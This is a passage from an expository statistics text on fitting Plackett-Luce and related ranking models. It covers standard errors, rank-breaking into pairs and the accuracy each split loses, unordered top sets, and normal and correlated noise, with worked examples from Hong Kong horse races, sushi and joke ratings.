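Here s runs over every ordered sequence of other items that could precede i in the top l places, including the empty sequence. Summing this quantity over all judgements that show i and taking the reciprocal gives the approximate variance of i's estimated utility.

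D can appear in a top-2 list either first, or second after A, B or C. The four terms are 0.090, 0.056, 0.037 and 0.022, which add up to 0.20. The number of sequences grows quickly with list length. Han and Xu put the computation for each judgement at k!/(k−l)!, the number of possible top-l lists from k items. With 14 items, there are 14 possible lists for a best-of-k choice, 2,184 for a top-3 list and about 87 billion for a full ranking.

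Han and Xu describe a trade-off between statistical efficiency and computation, in which a larger l reduces the standard deviation but requires more computation. In their laptop simulations with 1,000 items in sets of three to six, the standard deviations took 4 seconds to compute for best-of-k choices, 11 seconds for top-2 lists and 284 seconds for full rankings. The average standard deviations were 0.187, 0.135 and 0.105, respectively. They left out sets of seven because those made the calculation for full rankings extremely slow. The times don't include finding the estimates themselves, for which they used Hunter's algorithm at every list length. They fitted full rankings without difficulty in their other experiment, which did include sets of seven.

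The computation required also limited their analysis of real data. They studied horse races in Hong Kong from 1999 to 2005, removing horses with fewer than ten races and those that had won or lost every race. This left 2,814 horses and 6,328 races, each with 4 to 14 runners, most often 12 or 14. They did not apply maximum likelihood to the full finishing orders, or to the top places alone, citing the computation required. Instead, they used an estimator that splits each race into pairs of horses and needs less computation. The top-rated horse had an estimated utility of 5.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.81 to 6.50. The second had finished higher on average but had run only 11 races, and its interval was much wider, from 3.32 to 7.52.

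Their reason applies to the standard errors of full rankings but is a weak one for avoiding the other fits. The races contain at most 88,592 finishing places in total, so one evaluation of the full likelihood takes fewer than 200,000 steps. By their own formula, the standard errors for winners alone would need at most 14 terms per race for each horse.

### Avoiding the sum over orders

The formula considers every order in which other items could precede i, but the order makes no difference to i's next chance of winning. If A and B have both gone, D competes only with C, whichever of the two went first. It is therefore enough to sum over sets. Let F(S) be the probability that the items in S fill the first places in any order, with F = 1 for the empty set. Each value follows from smaller sets:

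F(S) = sum over items s in S of F(S without s) × P(s wins among all items outside S without s)

For A and B, this gives 1/5 + 6/35 = 13/35, the probability of the unordered top set in the first section. D then wins against C with probability 1/3, so the contribution to D's information is 13/35 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.083. Han and Xu also define their terms as sums over sets, but they write them out as sums over orders and use that form to calculate the amount of computation.

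With k items there are 2^k sets, and each takes at most about k steps, so the calculation takes about k × 2^k steps. For 14 items that is about 229,000 steps, which give the information about all 14 at once. A laptop can manage all 6,328 horse races, which would take at most 1.5 billion steps. But each extra item still roughly doubles the number of steps, and a 43-car race would need nearly 400 trillion.

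The race between clocks removes even this exponential growth. At any time t, whether one clock has rung is independent of whether the others have, so a product over items can replace the sum over sets. For a full ranking, the information about item i is

1 − w(i)² × ∫∫ exp(−w(i)(s + t)) × ∏ [1 − exp(−w(m)t) × (1 − exp(−w(m)s))] ds dt

where the product runs over the other items m and both integrals run from zero to infinity. The derivation starts from the fact that the information is 1 minus the expected sum of i's squared winning probabilities, (w(i)/W)², over the picks for which it is available. The race stays in a state with remaining weight W for an average time of 1/W, so this sum becomes an integral of w(i)²/W over time. Writing 1/W as the integral of exp(−sW) over s then separates the items. For two equal items, the formula gives 1/4, which agrees with p(i) × (1 − p(i)). A computer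 can evaluate the integrand on a grid of points, with about k steps at each. Shorter lists need an additional count of how many clocks have rung.

Most analysts need none of this, because the lists they already have contain the information. The second derivatives of the log-likelihood measure how sharply it curves at the estimate. For a given list, an item's second derivative involves only the picks that the judge actually made:

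observed information about i = sum of p(i) × (1 − p(i)) over the picks for which i was available

Running sums of 1/W and 1/W² give this for every item in about k + l steps. In the four-answer example, the observed information about D from a top-2 list is 0.23 if A comes first, 0.21 if B does, 0.20 if C does and 0.09 if D does. The probability-weighted average of these values is 0.20, the same as the sum over orders. Over many judgements the observed total approaches the expected one, so the two standard errors agree closely.

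The table compares the three sums for a set of 14 items.

| List length (l) | Orders | Sets | Picks actually made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 182 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 2,184 | 106 | 3 |
| 5 | 240,240 | 1,471 | 5 |
| 13 (full ranking) | 87,178,291,200 | 16,369 | 13 |

Hunter already used the observed second derivatives in 2004 to compute standard errors for the 43-car races. Han and Xu also write them out for their proofs, but use the sum over orders for the standard deviations in their simulations. The PlackettLuce package uses a related method that treats every pick as a separate choice. It expands a full ranking of 14 items into 104 rows of data, one for each item available at each pick. This is slower than using running sums, but the work grows far more slowly than a factorial.

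Simulation also avoids the sum. An analyst can draw random ringing times from the fitted weights, sort them into lists and average the observed information, or simulate whole datasets, refit the model to each and measure how much the estimates vary. The second method requires many fits, and with short lists some simulated datasets may have no finite estimate. Fang and colleagues also describe Bayesian samplers, which produce a range of plausible utilities instead of a single estimate. For sets of bounded size, each sweep takes time proportional to the number of judgements plus the number of items.

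Hunter warns against reading standard errors from second derivatives as the true standard deviation of the estimate, since there is always some chance that the data give no finite estimate. They also depend on which item is used as the reference. He measured every NASCAR driver against one who had raced only once, so even drivers with 36 races had standard errors of about 1.05, compared with about 1.5 for most drivers with one race. *Modelling rankings in R* offers "quasi standard errors", which don't change with the reference item.

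Hunter's approach also inverts the whole matrix of second derivatives to account for errors in the estimates of an item's rivals. Han and Xu's large-sample result makes this unnecessary when the comparison graph is dense and balanced enough. Otherwise, the inversion takes on the order of n³ operations, or about 22 billion for the 2,814 horses, whether the analyst uses only the winners or every finishing place.

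## Splitting a list into pairs

Much software for estimating utilities accepts only pairwise comparisons. To use it on longer lists, an analyst can split each list into pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model as if every pair came from a separate judgement. Statisticians call this rank-breaking. Han and Xu used it for the Hong Kong horse races, and OpenAI used it on the rankings behind its InstructGPT language models. A good split loses little accuracy, but a bad one leads to the wrong utilities however many judgements the analyst collects. Most splits also make the estimates look more precise than they are.

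### Ways to split a ranking

Suppose a judge ranks the four answers in the order A, B, C, D. Full breaking takes all six pairs that this ranking implies. If the judge names only the best two, five pairs remain, because the list doesn't show whether C beats D. In general, the first item on a list beats k−1 others, the second beats k−2, and so on:

pairs from a top-l list = (k−1) + (k−2) + … + (k−l) = l(2k−l−1)/2

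With 14 items, a best-of-14 choice gives 13 pairs, a top-3 list gives 36 and a full ranking gives 91.

Adjacent breaking keeps only the neighbouring pairs, A over B, B over C and C over D, which together imply the other three. In non-overlapping breaking, the analyst pairs up the items before looking at the ranking and puts no item in more than one pair. If the analyst has paired A with C and B with D, this ranking gives A over C and B over D.

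If judges follow the Plackett-Luce model and the four answers, A to D, have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, A should win 80% of its pairs against D. The table shows how often A wins those pairs under different splits.

| Split | Pairs from the ranking A, B, C, D | Share of A–D pairs that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All six | 0.80 |
| Top-2 | A over B, C and D; B over C and D | 0.80 |
| Non-overlapping | A over C; B over D | 0.80 |
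| Last two only | C over D | 0.80 |
| Adjacent | A over B; B over C; C over D | 0.70 |
| Best and worst named | All except B over C | 0.82 |
| Worst against the rest | A, B and C over D | 0.88 |
| Best against worst | A over D | 0.92 |

Adjacent breaking makes the answers look too similar. With an unlimited number of rankings, the fitted weights would be proportional to about 2.5, 2.1, 1.7 and 1, instead of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A usually finishes well above D, so the two are adjacent mainly when A has done unusually badly or D unusually well. Comparing only the best answer with the worst makes them look too different. D can beat A in such a pair only by coming first while A comes last, which takes two upsets in the same ranking.

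### Which splits are safe

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the odds of picking A over D are 4 to 1 whenever both are available. An analyst who pairs each picked item with every remaining item will therefore record A over D four times as often as D over A, which is the correct ratio.

An adjacent pair adds the condition that the lower-ranked item is picked immediately after the higher-ranked one. A comes first and D second with probability 4/10 × 1/6 = 1/15. D comes first and A second with probability 1/10 × 4/9 = 2/45. When A and D take the top two places, the odds that A is first are therefore 3 to 2 instead of 4 to 1.

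*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) proves that full and top-l breaking are consistent, and that adjacent breaking is consistent only if all the utilities are equal. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) gives the general rule for splits that select pairs by rank. Under Plackett-Luce, such a split is consistent if and only if it pairs every rank it uses as a winner with every rank below it.

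Pairs from the bottom of a full ranking obey this rule. The last two items obey it as a single pair because the final pick is a choice between just those two. In sets of three or more items, no other single pair of ranks does. (An example in the 2014 paper names the top two ranks instead, which contradicts the paper's own theorem.) Pairing the last item with every item above it breaks the rule, so an analyst can't treat the choice of a worst item as k−1 pairwise defeats.

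Non-overlapping breaking selects pairs by item instead of by rank. It is consistent because the chance that one item beats another doesn't depend on which other items the judge saw. Its pairs are also independent, since they share no items.

Khetan and Oh warn that using every pair implied by a judge's response can give inconsistent estimates. Top-l lists and full rankings don't have this problem, but some other partial responses do. If a judge names only A as the best of four answers and D as the worst, then B and C each beat D, but the judge hasn't compared B with C. A consistent split keeps only A's three wins and ignores which answer came last.

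Khetan and Oh compared consistent and inconsistent splits using simulated judgements of 128 items that revealed eight ranks at random positions. The squared error fell in proportion to the number of judgements with a consistent split, but not when the same number of pairs was chosen at random from each ranking. They note that an inconsistent split can still be more accurate in a small study, because its estimates may vary less.

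These rules depend on the noise distribution. If judges pick the worst item first, the rule reverses, and each rank must be compared with every rank above it. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that only full breaking is consistent when the noise is normal.

### The accuracy lost by full breaking

In a full ranking of k items, the item ranked r-th wins k − r of its pairwise comparisons. Han and Xu show that full breaking therefore chooses the utilities that make each item's predicted average rank equal its observed average rank. This explains why the method works even though it treats dependent pairs as independent. It also makes the loss of accuracy easy to calculate when all utilities are equal.

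An item is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to k, so the variance of its rank is (k²−1)/12. A small increase in its utility raises its expected number of wins by 1/4 of that increase for each opponent, or (k−1)/4 in total. Dividing the variance by the square of this sensitivity gives the variance of the estimated utility from one judgement that includes the item:

[(k²−1)/12] / [(k−1)/4]² = 4(k+1) / (3(k−1))

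The information in a full ranking is k − H_k, shared equally by k items, so the corresponding variance for maximum likelihood is k/(k − H_k). The ratio of the two is

efficiency of full breaking = 3k(k−1) / (4(k+1)(k − H_k))

The efficiency of full breaking relative to maximum likelihood is 1 for two items, 0.94 for four and 0.875 for nine, and it approaches 0.75 as the set grows. With nine items, full breaking needs about 14% more judgements than maximum likelihood for the same accuracy. Non-overlapping breaking is much less efficient, at 0.52 for four items and 0.32 for nine, because it discards most of the ranking.

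Full breaking uses every comparison in the ranking but gives early picks too much weight. When m items remain, a pick produces m−1 pairs. At equal utilities, these pairs push the estimates in the same direction as the pick does in the full likelihood, but m/2 times as hard. In a full ranking of nine items, the first pick therefore has 4.5 times as much weight relative to the last pick as it would under maximum likelihood. In a short list from a large set, m barely changes between picks, so splitting loses almost no accuracy.

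### False standard errors

Software that treats the pairs as independent also reports the wrong standard errors. If each judgement gave k−1 independent comparisons, each with information 1/4 about the item, the variance would be 4/(k−1). The true variance is 4(k+1)/(3(k−1)), so the software understates it by a factor of (k+1)/3.

For four items of equal utility, the factor is 1.7, and an interval that should contain the true utility 95% of the time contains it about 87% of the time. For nine items, the factor is 3.3 and the coverage falls to 72%. For 14 items, the coverage falls to 62%. Collecting more judgements doesn't improve the coverage, because the reported and true variances shrink at the same rate.

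Short lists produce fewer pairs but distort the variance even more. All k−1 pairs from a best-of-k choice come from a single decision, and the software understates the variance by a factor of k/2. The table gives the results for equal utilities and equally weighted pairs.

| Items shown (k) | List length (l) | Pairs | Efficiency | Factor by which the variance is understated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
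| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3 (full ranking) | 6 | 0.94 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 21 | 0.99 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 5 | 30 | 0.96 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 8 (full ranking) | 36 | 0.88 | 3.3 |

Dividing the number of pairs by the last column gives the equivalent number of independent comparisons. When a ranking of nine items is split into its 36 pairs, they are equivalent to 10.8 independent comparisons. With maximum likelihood, the same ranking is equivalent to 12.3.

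The remedy is to calculate the variance from whole judgements instead of single pairs. Statisticians call the standard version a sandwich estimate because it places the observed variability of the judgements between two copies of the inverse sensitivity. Zhao and Xia (2018) prove in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* that this estimate gives the correct large-sample variance for consistent splits of full rankings. An analyst can also estimate the variance by repeatedly resampling whole judgements with replacement and refitting the model.

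### When the utilities differ

Han and Xu give a variance formula for full breaking that holds at any utilities, under conditions like those for their other large-sample results:

variance of i's estimate = R(i) / S(i)²

Here S(i) is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the pairs that include item i, where p is the probability that i wins the pair. R(i) is the sum, over all the judgements that include i, of the variance of its rank:

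variance of i's rank = sum over j of p(i,j) × (1 − p(i,j)) + 2 × sum over pairs j, m of [w(i)/(w(i) + w(j) + w(m)) − p(i,j) × p(i,m)]

The fraction is the probability that i beats both j and m. The formula involves at most three items at a time, so it takes on the order of k² steps for each item in a judgement. For eight items, Han and Xu's sum over orders for maximum likelihood takes 720 times as many. The formula saves computation only relative to that sum, because standard errors from the observed second derivatives, described in the previous section, take even less.

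For the answers with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the formula gives an efficiency of 0.97 for A but 0.88 for D. The value of 0.94 for equal utilities therefore overstates the efficiency for D, the weakest answer.

The race between clocks explains why weak items lose more accuracy under full breaking. In a very large set, the ranking nearly determines when each clock rang. Maximum likelihood in effect averages an item's ringing times, while full breaking averages its ranks. A strong item's clock rings early, when rank rises nearly in proportion to time, so the average rank works almost as well. A weak item's clock tends to ring after most of the others, when even a long delay changes its rank by only a few places.

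When all items have equal utility, full breaking gives a squared error 33% higher than maximum likelihood in very large sets. If the utilities are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the average increase is about 55% by Han and Xu's formula. The increase is 8% for the strongest items and 165% for the weakest.

Hajek and colleagues included full breaking in their simulation of 1,024 items with utilities between −2 and 2. For sets of 2 to 512 items, they describe its error as about twice the Cramér-Rao limit, but they plotted the logarithm of the error, so "twice" could refer to either the error or its logarithm. Han and Xu's formula predicts an error of about one and a half times the limit for the same set sizes.

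The limit in that plot also assumes equal utilities. A set of two is already a pair, so all of the excess over the limit comes from pairs that match a strong item with a weak one. With sets of 512, maximum likelihood comes close to the limit, so nearly all of the excess comes from splitting.

Hajek and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the squared error of full breaking with random assignment. This bound has the same form as their bound for maximum likelihood, but when b is 2 its constant is over 100 times smaller, even though full breaking was less accurate in the simulation. The proofs therefore show that both methods improve at a similar rate, but not which is more accurate.

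Splitting lost less accuracy in Han and Xu's simulations, which used closer utilities and smaller sets. In sets of three to six items, full breaking had an average standard deviation of 0.112, compared with 0.105 for maximum likelihood on the same rankings and 0.135 for maximum likelihood on top-2 lists. Splitting a full ranking was therefore much better than asking for a shorter list. In sets of five, the standard deviations were 0.130 for full breaking and 0.124 for maximum likelihood on full rankings, which imply an efficiency of 0.91, close to the 0.92 given by the equal-utility formula.

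The 95% intervals from the corrected formula contained the true utility about 95% of the time. Computing the standard deviations for the mixed sets took 5.5 seconds with full breaking and 284 seconds with the sum over orders. In a separate experiment by Han and Xu, full breaking's largest error was the smaller of the two in about a fifth of the simulated datasets.

For races between 14 evenly matched horses, treating the 91 pairs from each race as independent would have made the confidence intervals about 2.2 times too narrow. Han and Xu's published intervals use the corrected formula.

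### Counting some pairs more than others

Because full breaking gives the early picks too much influence, an analyst can give their pairs less weight. Khetan and Oh weight each pair by one over the number of items ranked below the winner, so the weights for each pick add up to one. In the ranking A, B, C, D, each of A's three wins counts as 1/3, each of B's two wins as 1/2, and C's win over D as 1.

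When all items have equal utility, this raises the efficiency of splitting a full ranking from 0.94 to 0.97 for four items, and from 0.875 to 0.97 for nine. The ideal multiplier is one over the number of items available for the pick, including the winner. With it, splitting is as efficient as maximum likelihood. For long lists, the two rules differ only near the bottom of the ranking.

In Khetan and Oh's simulations of top-l lists, splitting with their multipliers was as accurate as maximum likelihood, while splitting with equal multipliers gave larger errors. Hajek and colleagues had left open whether splitting could be as accurate as maximum likelihood, and the simulations suggest that it can. But Khetan and Oh's error bound for top-l lists doesn't show that their multipliers help, because the proof uses the same multiplier for every rank in a list.

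Sets of different sizes raise a similar problem. A ranking of six items produces 15 pairs and a ranking of three produces three, so larger sets have too much influence if every pair counts equally. Hajek and colleagues multiply each pair by 1/(k−1) to correct for this. At equal utilities, the best multiplier for full breaking is proportional to 1/(k+1). For the mixture of sets in Han and Xu's simulation, this multiplier would raise the efficiency from 0.90 to 0.92.

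Zhao and Xia place these methods in the framework of composite likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of parts of the data as if the parts were independent. They allow one multiplier for each pair of ranks and another for each pair of items, and they prove exactly which choices are consistent for full rankings under Plackett-Luce:

- All pairs with the same winning rank must have the same rank multiplier.
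- The item multiplier for A and B must not depend on which of them wins.
- The pairs of items with positive multipliers must link the whole collection.

The choice of item multipliers matters when utilities differ widely, because a close comparison provides more information than a one-sided one. Zhao and Xia first fit the model with Khetan and Oh's multipliers, then refit it with an additional multiplier of 1/(d + 4) for each pair of items, where d is the estimated gap between the two items' utilities. They tested this on full rankings of ten items with utilities between 0 and 5, averaging the results over 50,000 simulated datasets.

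With many rankings, the second fit reduced the error but took longer. Two rounds of Maystre and Grossglauser's spectral method were more accurate but slower than either fit. Zhao and Xia chose their multiplier by intuition and knew of no efficient way to calculate the best one.

### What splitting saves

The 2013 paper by Azari Soufiani and colleagues avoids repeated rounds of fitting altogether. It finds the weights that satisfy one equation for each item i:

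w(i) × (number of pairs that i lost) = sum over opponents j of w(j) × (number of times i beat j)

At the true weights, the two sides are equal on average for any consistent split. The equations are linear, so a computer can solve them directly. In simulations with ten items, this method with full breaking was about as accurate as ten rounds of Hunter's algorithm, and much faster. It ordered the items slightly better in most cases, perhaps because Hunter's algorithm needed more rounds. On the sushi rankings, Hunter's algorithm was more accurate, but Azari Soufiani and colleagues had defined the truth as that algorithm's fit to all 5,000 rankings.

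The difference in speed depends partly on the software. Azari Soufiani and colleagues say that one round of Hunter's algorithm takes around k³ steps per ranking. With running sums, it needs only about 2k. Khetan and Oh state that splitting top-l lists saves no computation, because maximum likelihood is already efficient for them. They also found that the linear equations took about a quarter as long as their own method but gave larger errors.

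Splitting rankings into pairs saves time when many judges rank a small collection, because an analyst can count the pairs once and use only the counts in each round of fitting. Ten kinds of sushi form 45 pairs, each with two possible orders, so 5,000 rankings reduce to 90 counts. With thousands of items and few judgements about each, splitting makes the data larger, since every ranking of 14 items becomes 91 pairs.

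Splitting lists into pairs does not produce finite estimates for items that lack them. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that their equations for full breaking have a unique solution with positive weights exactly when the maximum likelihood estimate exists. Splits that discard pairs can lack such a solution even when the maximum likelihood estimate exists.

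## Unordered top sets and other models of noise

Many judges never put their favourites in order. Someone who gives three films five stars and six other films fewer has identified their top three of the nine, but not their favourite. Clicks on a page of recommendations give the same kind of data. Under the Plackett-Luce model, such an unordered top set takes more computation to fit than an ordered list of the same items, though it often carries almost as much information.

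### The hidden orders

The probability of an unordered top set is the sum of the probabilities of every possible order of its items, so a set of m items requires m! products. That is 40,320 products for eight items and about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20.

Summing over sets instead of orders, as for the standard errors earlier, cuts the work to roughly m × 2^m steps. For 20 items, that is about 21 million steps, which is feasible for one judgement but slow for thousands.

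*Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) proves that, despite the sum, the log-likelihood of an unordered top set is still concave in the utilities, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The proof covers any independent noise whose log-density is concave, including normal and Gumbel noise.

### What the order was worth

All m! products have the same numerator, the product of the m named weights, and differ only in their denominators, which shrink as items are chosen. If A and B are the best two of the four answers, the second denominator is 6 when A came first and 7 when B did. The odds that A came first are therefore 7 to 6, closer to even than the usual 4 to 3 odds that A ranks above B. When there are many items to choose from and no dominant favourite, the denominators hardly change. The order of the named items is then close to random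 whatever their utilities, so it gives little information about those utilities.

At equal utilities the loss has an exact formula. Write h for H_k − H_(k−m), the sum of the winning probabilities 1/k, 1/(k−1) and so on over the m picks. An unnamed item was available for every pick and lost them all, so the derivative of the log-probability with respect to its utility is −h. The derivatives of all k items add up to zero, because raising every utility equally changes nothing. The m named items are interchangeable, so each has the derivative (k−m)h/m. Squaring these and adding them up gives

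information in an unordered top set = (k−m)h² + m × [(k−m)h/m]² = (H_k − H_(k−m))² × k(k−m)/m

The table compares this with the information in an ordered list when the judge sees nine items.

| Items named (m) | Possible orders | Information with the order | Information without it | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.62 | 2.59 | 99% |
| 5 | 120 | 4.25 | 4.00 | 94% |
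| 6 | 720 | 5.00 | 4.46 | 89% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 5.67 | 4.54 | 80% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 6.17 | 3.76 | 61% |

A researcher who asks for the best three of nine items loses little information by not asking for their order. The loss grows for larger top sets, and naming the best eight without order gives less information than naming the best seven, because it only identifies the worst item.

Even so, naming the worst of nine items gives more than four times as much information as naming the best. Gumbel noise has a long upper tail and a short lower one, so a lucky draw can put a weak item first more easily than an unlucky draw can put a strong item last. In very large sets, the most informative unordered top set contains about 80% of the items and keeps about 65% of the information in a full ranking.

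Unequal utilities make the order somewhat more valuable. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an unordered top two has information of 1.20 and an ordered top two has 1.30. The unordered set keeps 93% of the information, compared with 96% when the four answers are equally good.

Khetan and Oh simulated 100,000 judgements about 512 items with utilities between −2 and 2. When the top set was small relative to the number of items shown, their estimates were as accurate as estimates that also used the order of the items within it. With 16 items per judgement, the error began to rise as the top set grew, which is consistent with the formula for sets that leave out only a few items.

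### Dropping the large groups

Star ratings usually sort items into more than two groups. In the race between clocks, whenever one clock rings, the remaining clocks behave as if they had just started. The five-star items are therefore an unordered top set of everything shown, the four-star items are an unordered top set of what remains, and so on. The probability of the whole rating is the product of the group probabilities. With groups of one, two and three items above a bottom group, the calculation needs 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 terms.

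Splitting the groups into pairs avoids the sums but biases the estimates. If an analyst pairs each of the best two answers with each of the other two, A wins 83% of its recorded pairs against D instead of the correct 80%.

Khetan and Oh's order-M estimator uses the exact probability of every group with at most M items and drops the larger groups. If the researcher fixes the group sizes in advance, the estimator is consistent whenever M is large enough to retain at least one group. A larger M uses more of the data but takes longer to compute.

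To measure this exchange, they consider N judges who each sort all n items into groups of one, two, three and so on, leaving most items in the bottom group. Each evaluation of the gradient, which the fitting program needs at every step, takes on the order of M!·n·N operations. The groups that the estimator uses contain M(M+1)/2 items per judge, and the root mean squared error per item is at most a constant times

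√(n log n / (N × M²))

An error of ε therefore requires M to be about (1/ε) × √(n log n/N). Substituting this into the cost gives a running time proportional to

⌈(1/ε) × √(n log n/N)⌉! × n × N

where the brackets mean rounding up. Four times as many judges allow the analyst to halve M, and the factorial can fall by more than the data grow. The next table illustrates this for a fixed accuracy. It assumes that the error depends only on the total number of items in the groups used, and it counts the terms for all of those groups.

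| Largest group used (M) | Items in the groups used, per judge | Judges needed | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,500 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 6 | 2,500 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 15,000 | 0.10 |

Going from M = 5 to M = 3 cuts computing time by 85% but requires two and a half times as many judges. Going from M = 2 to M = 1 triples the number of judges and saves no computing time. Since judges usually cost more than computing, an analyst would rarely want to use more judges to save computing time unless the extra data already existed. The error bound can't be used to choose M, because its constant is at least 40 × exp(7b) when the utilities lie between −b and b, which is about 48 million for b = 2.

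Khetan and Oh tested the estimator on 256 simulated items with utilities between −2 and 2. Each judge saw 32 random items and sorted 15 of them into groups of one to five items. For every M from 1 to 5, the squared error fell in proportion to the number of judges, and a larger M gave a smaller error. When all the implied pairs were used instead, the error stopped falling as the data grew. The equal-utility formula gives a rough idea of how much each M should help. M = 1 uses 1.0 of the 14.3 units of information in each judgement, M = 3 uses 5.8 and M = 5 uses all 14.3. Knowing the order within the groups would add only 0.3%.

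They also used two real datasets. In the first, 5,000 people had each ranked ten kinds of sushi out of 100. Khetan and Oh erased the order within the top m and within the rest. For m up to 6, their estimates were as accurate as those of an analyst who knew the order of the top m. According to the formula, the loss of information is 8% for six of ten and 13% for seven. In the second dataset, 24,983 people had each rated between 36 and 100 jokes. Khetan and Oh cut each person's ranking into groups of two to five jokes. Their estimates were again close in accuracy to those of the analyst who knew the order, and were more accurate than those of the pairwise method. In both cases they defined the true utilities as the Plackett-Luce fit to the complete data, so the results show that estimates from groups can reproduce that fit, but not that the model describes people's tastes.

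### One integral instead of a sum

The trade-off between data and time depends on the factorial sum, which Ma and colleagues avoid. An unordered top set means that all the named items' clocks ring before any of the others. Let R be the total weight of the unnamed items. The first of their clocks rings at time t with density R × exp(−Rt), and by then the clock of a named item a has rung with probability 1 − exp(−w(a)t). These events are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Replacing exp(−Rt) with u gives

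P(top set) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∏ [1 − u^(w(a)/R)] du

where the product runs over the m named items. For A and B, R is 3 and the integrand is (1 − u^(4/3)) × (1 − u). The integral is 1 − 3/7 − 1/2 + 3/10 = 13/35, which matches the sum over both orders.

A computer evaluates the product at a series of points between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the utilities stay within a suitable range, the number of points needed for a given numerical error grows in proportion to m for the likelihood and to m² for its gradient. They give the total amount of computation for a judgement of k items as order k + m³/ε, where ε is now the numerical error.

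The experiments all used 10,000 points. With that many points, the integral takes about 200,000 steps for a 20-item top set, a hundredth as many as the sum over sets. It becomes faster than the sum over sets at about 14 items. For a group of five, the direct sum has 120 terms and is much faster than the integral.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the integral also improves the order-M estimator, because the analyst no longer has to drop the large groups. In their simulations, with up to 100,000 items, the top three of four groups together contained as many as 500 items. Their method recovered the utilities more accurately than two pairwise methods and an older method that replaces the sum with a simple lower bound. It was slower on small collections, but at 100,000 items it took about as long as the lower-bound method. One of the pairwise methods ran out of memory at that size.

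They then trained neural networks to choose labels for documents, treating each document's correct labels as an unordered top set of all the labels. On a dataset with about 76 correct labels per document, the network's first choice was correct 47.6% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the better pairwise method. With about five correct labels per document, the two were nearly level, at 78.1% and 77.6%, and the pairwise method did slightly better on the first three choices. Ma and colleagues attribute these close results to the small amount of information lost in converting a short set of labels into pairs.

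### Normal noise

All these shortcuts rely on Gumbel noise, under which the winner's identity gives no information about the order of the other items. Normal noise lacks this property, so an analyst can't multiply the probabilities of successive picks as if they were separate choices, and even the probability of an ordered list has no simple formula.

If the noise is independent between items, the probability of a best-of-k choice is still only a one-dimensional integral. Cotton (2026) describes the calculation in *Scalable Inversion of Contests with Correlated Performances, Including Softmax and Multinomial Probit*. For each possible winning score, the analyst multiplies the winner's density by the probability that all the rivals do worse, then integrates over the score.

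A longer list needs one such integral for each named item, working up from the bottom. Let Φ be the normal distribution function, φ its density and Q_l(x) the probability that every unnamed item scores below x. Then

Q_l(x) = product over the unnamed items of Φ(x − u(i))

Q_(j−1)(x) = ∫ from −∞ to x of φ(y − u(a(j))) × Q_j(y) dy, for j = l, l−1, …, 1

The probability of the list is the value of Q_0 when x is very large. On a grid of scores, each integral is a running sum. The product takes k−l steps per grid point and the integrals take l, so the total is about k steps per grid point for any list length. With 14 items and 1,000 grid points, the calculation takes about 14,000 steps, compared with 27 for a full ranking under Plackett-Luce.

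Some researchers have used more computationally intensive methods for the same probability. *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension* (2014) treats the likelihood of ten ranked items as a ten-dimensional integral and estimates it by simulation. It reports that its simulator gives less variable estimates than the standard one, but when the noise is independent, the running sums make simulation unnecessary.

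An unordered top set is no harder to fit than an ordered list in this model. The analyst computes the probability that every named item beats the highest score among the unnamed items by integrating over that score.

Normal noise also changes how much information each rank provides. At equal utilities, the derivative for the item in a given place is the average value of the draw in that place among k standard normal draws. For nine items, these averages are 1.49 for first place, 0.93 for second, 0.57 for third, 0.27 for fourth and 0 for fifth, then −0.27, −0.57, −0.93 and −1.49 for sixth to ninth. Under Plackett-Luce, the derivatives for first and last place are 0.89 and −1.83. The table gives the resulting information as a share of the information in a full ranking of nine items.

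| Items named | Plackett-Luce, ordered | Plackett-Luce, unordered | Normal noise, ordered | Normal noise, unordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 42% | 42% | 70% | 64% |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | 94% | 64% |
| 8 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 36% |

Short lists do much better under normal noise than under Plackett-Luce. A best-of-nine choice carries as much information as 3.9 random pairs, compared with 1.8 under Plackett-Luce, and a top-3 list gives 70% of the information in a full ranking. Omitting the order within the top three loses 9% of the list's information, compared with 1% under Plackett-Luce. The choice of list length therefore depends on the shape of the noise. A pilot study of pairwise comparisons would be little help in choosing between the two models, because they make almost the same predictions for pairs.

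Horse racing offers some evidence that the difference matters. Cotton quotes Benter, who ran a very profitable betting operation in Hong Kong and wrote in 1994 that the Plackett-Luce rule for predicting second and third places from win probabilities "is significantly biased and should not be used for betting purposes." Han and Xu fitted the Plackett-Luce model to Hong Kong races. The bias counts against Plackett-Luce in this setting but doesn't show that normal noise is right.

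Normal noise also limits the use of pairs, because the only consistent way to split a ranking by rank is then full breaking, which uses every pair. A top-l list that leaves two or more items unranked doesn't give the order of every pair, so no split by rank is guaranteed to be consistent for it. Pairs still work well for full rankings. In simulations with ten items, the composite likelihood method of Zhao and Xia was faster and more accurate than an earlier method based on matching averages.

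### Correlated noise

Independent noise is a poor assumption when items resemble each other. A judge who dislikes long answers will mark all of them down. In the earlier example, adding a copy of A lowers B's chance of winning from 3/7 to 3/11 under Plackett-Luce. If A and its copy always received the same noise, B's chance would stay at 3/7.

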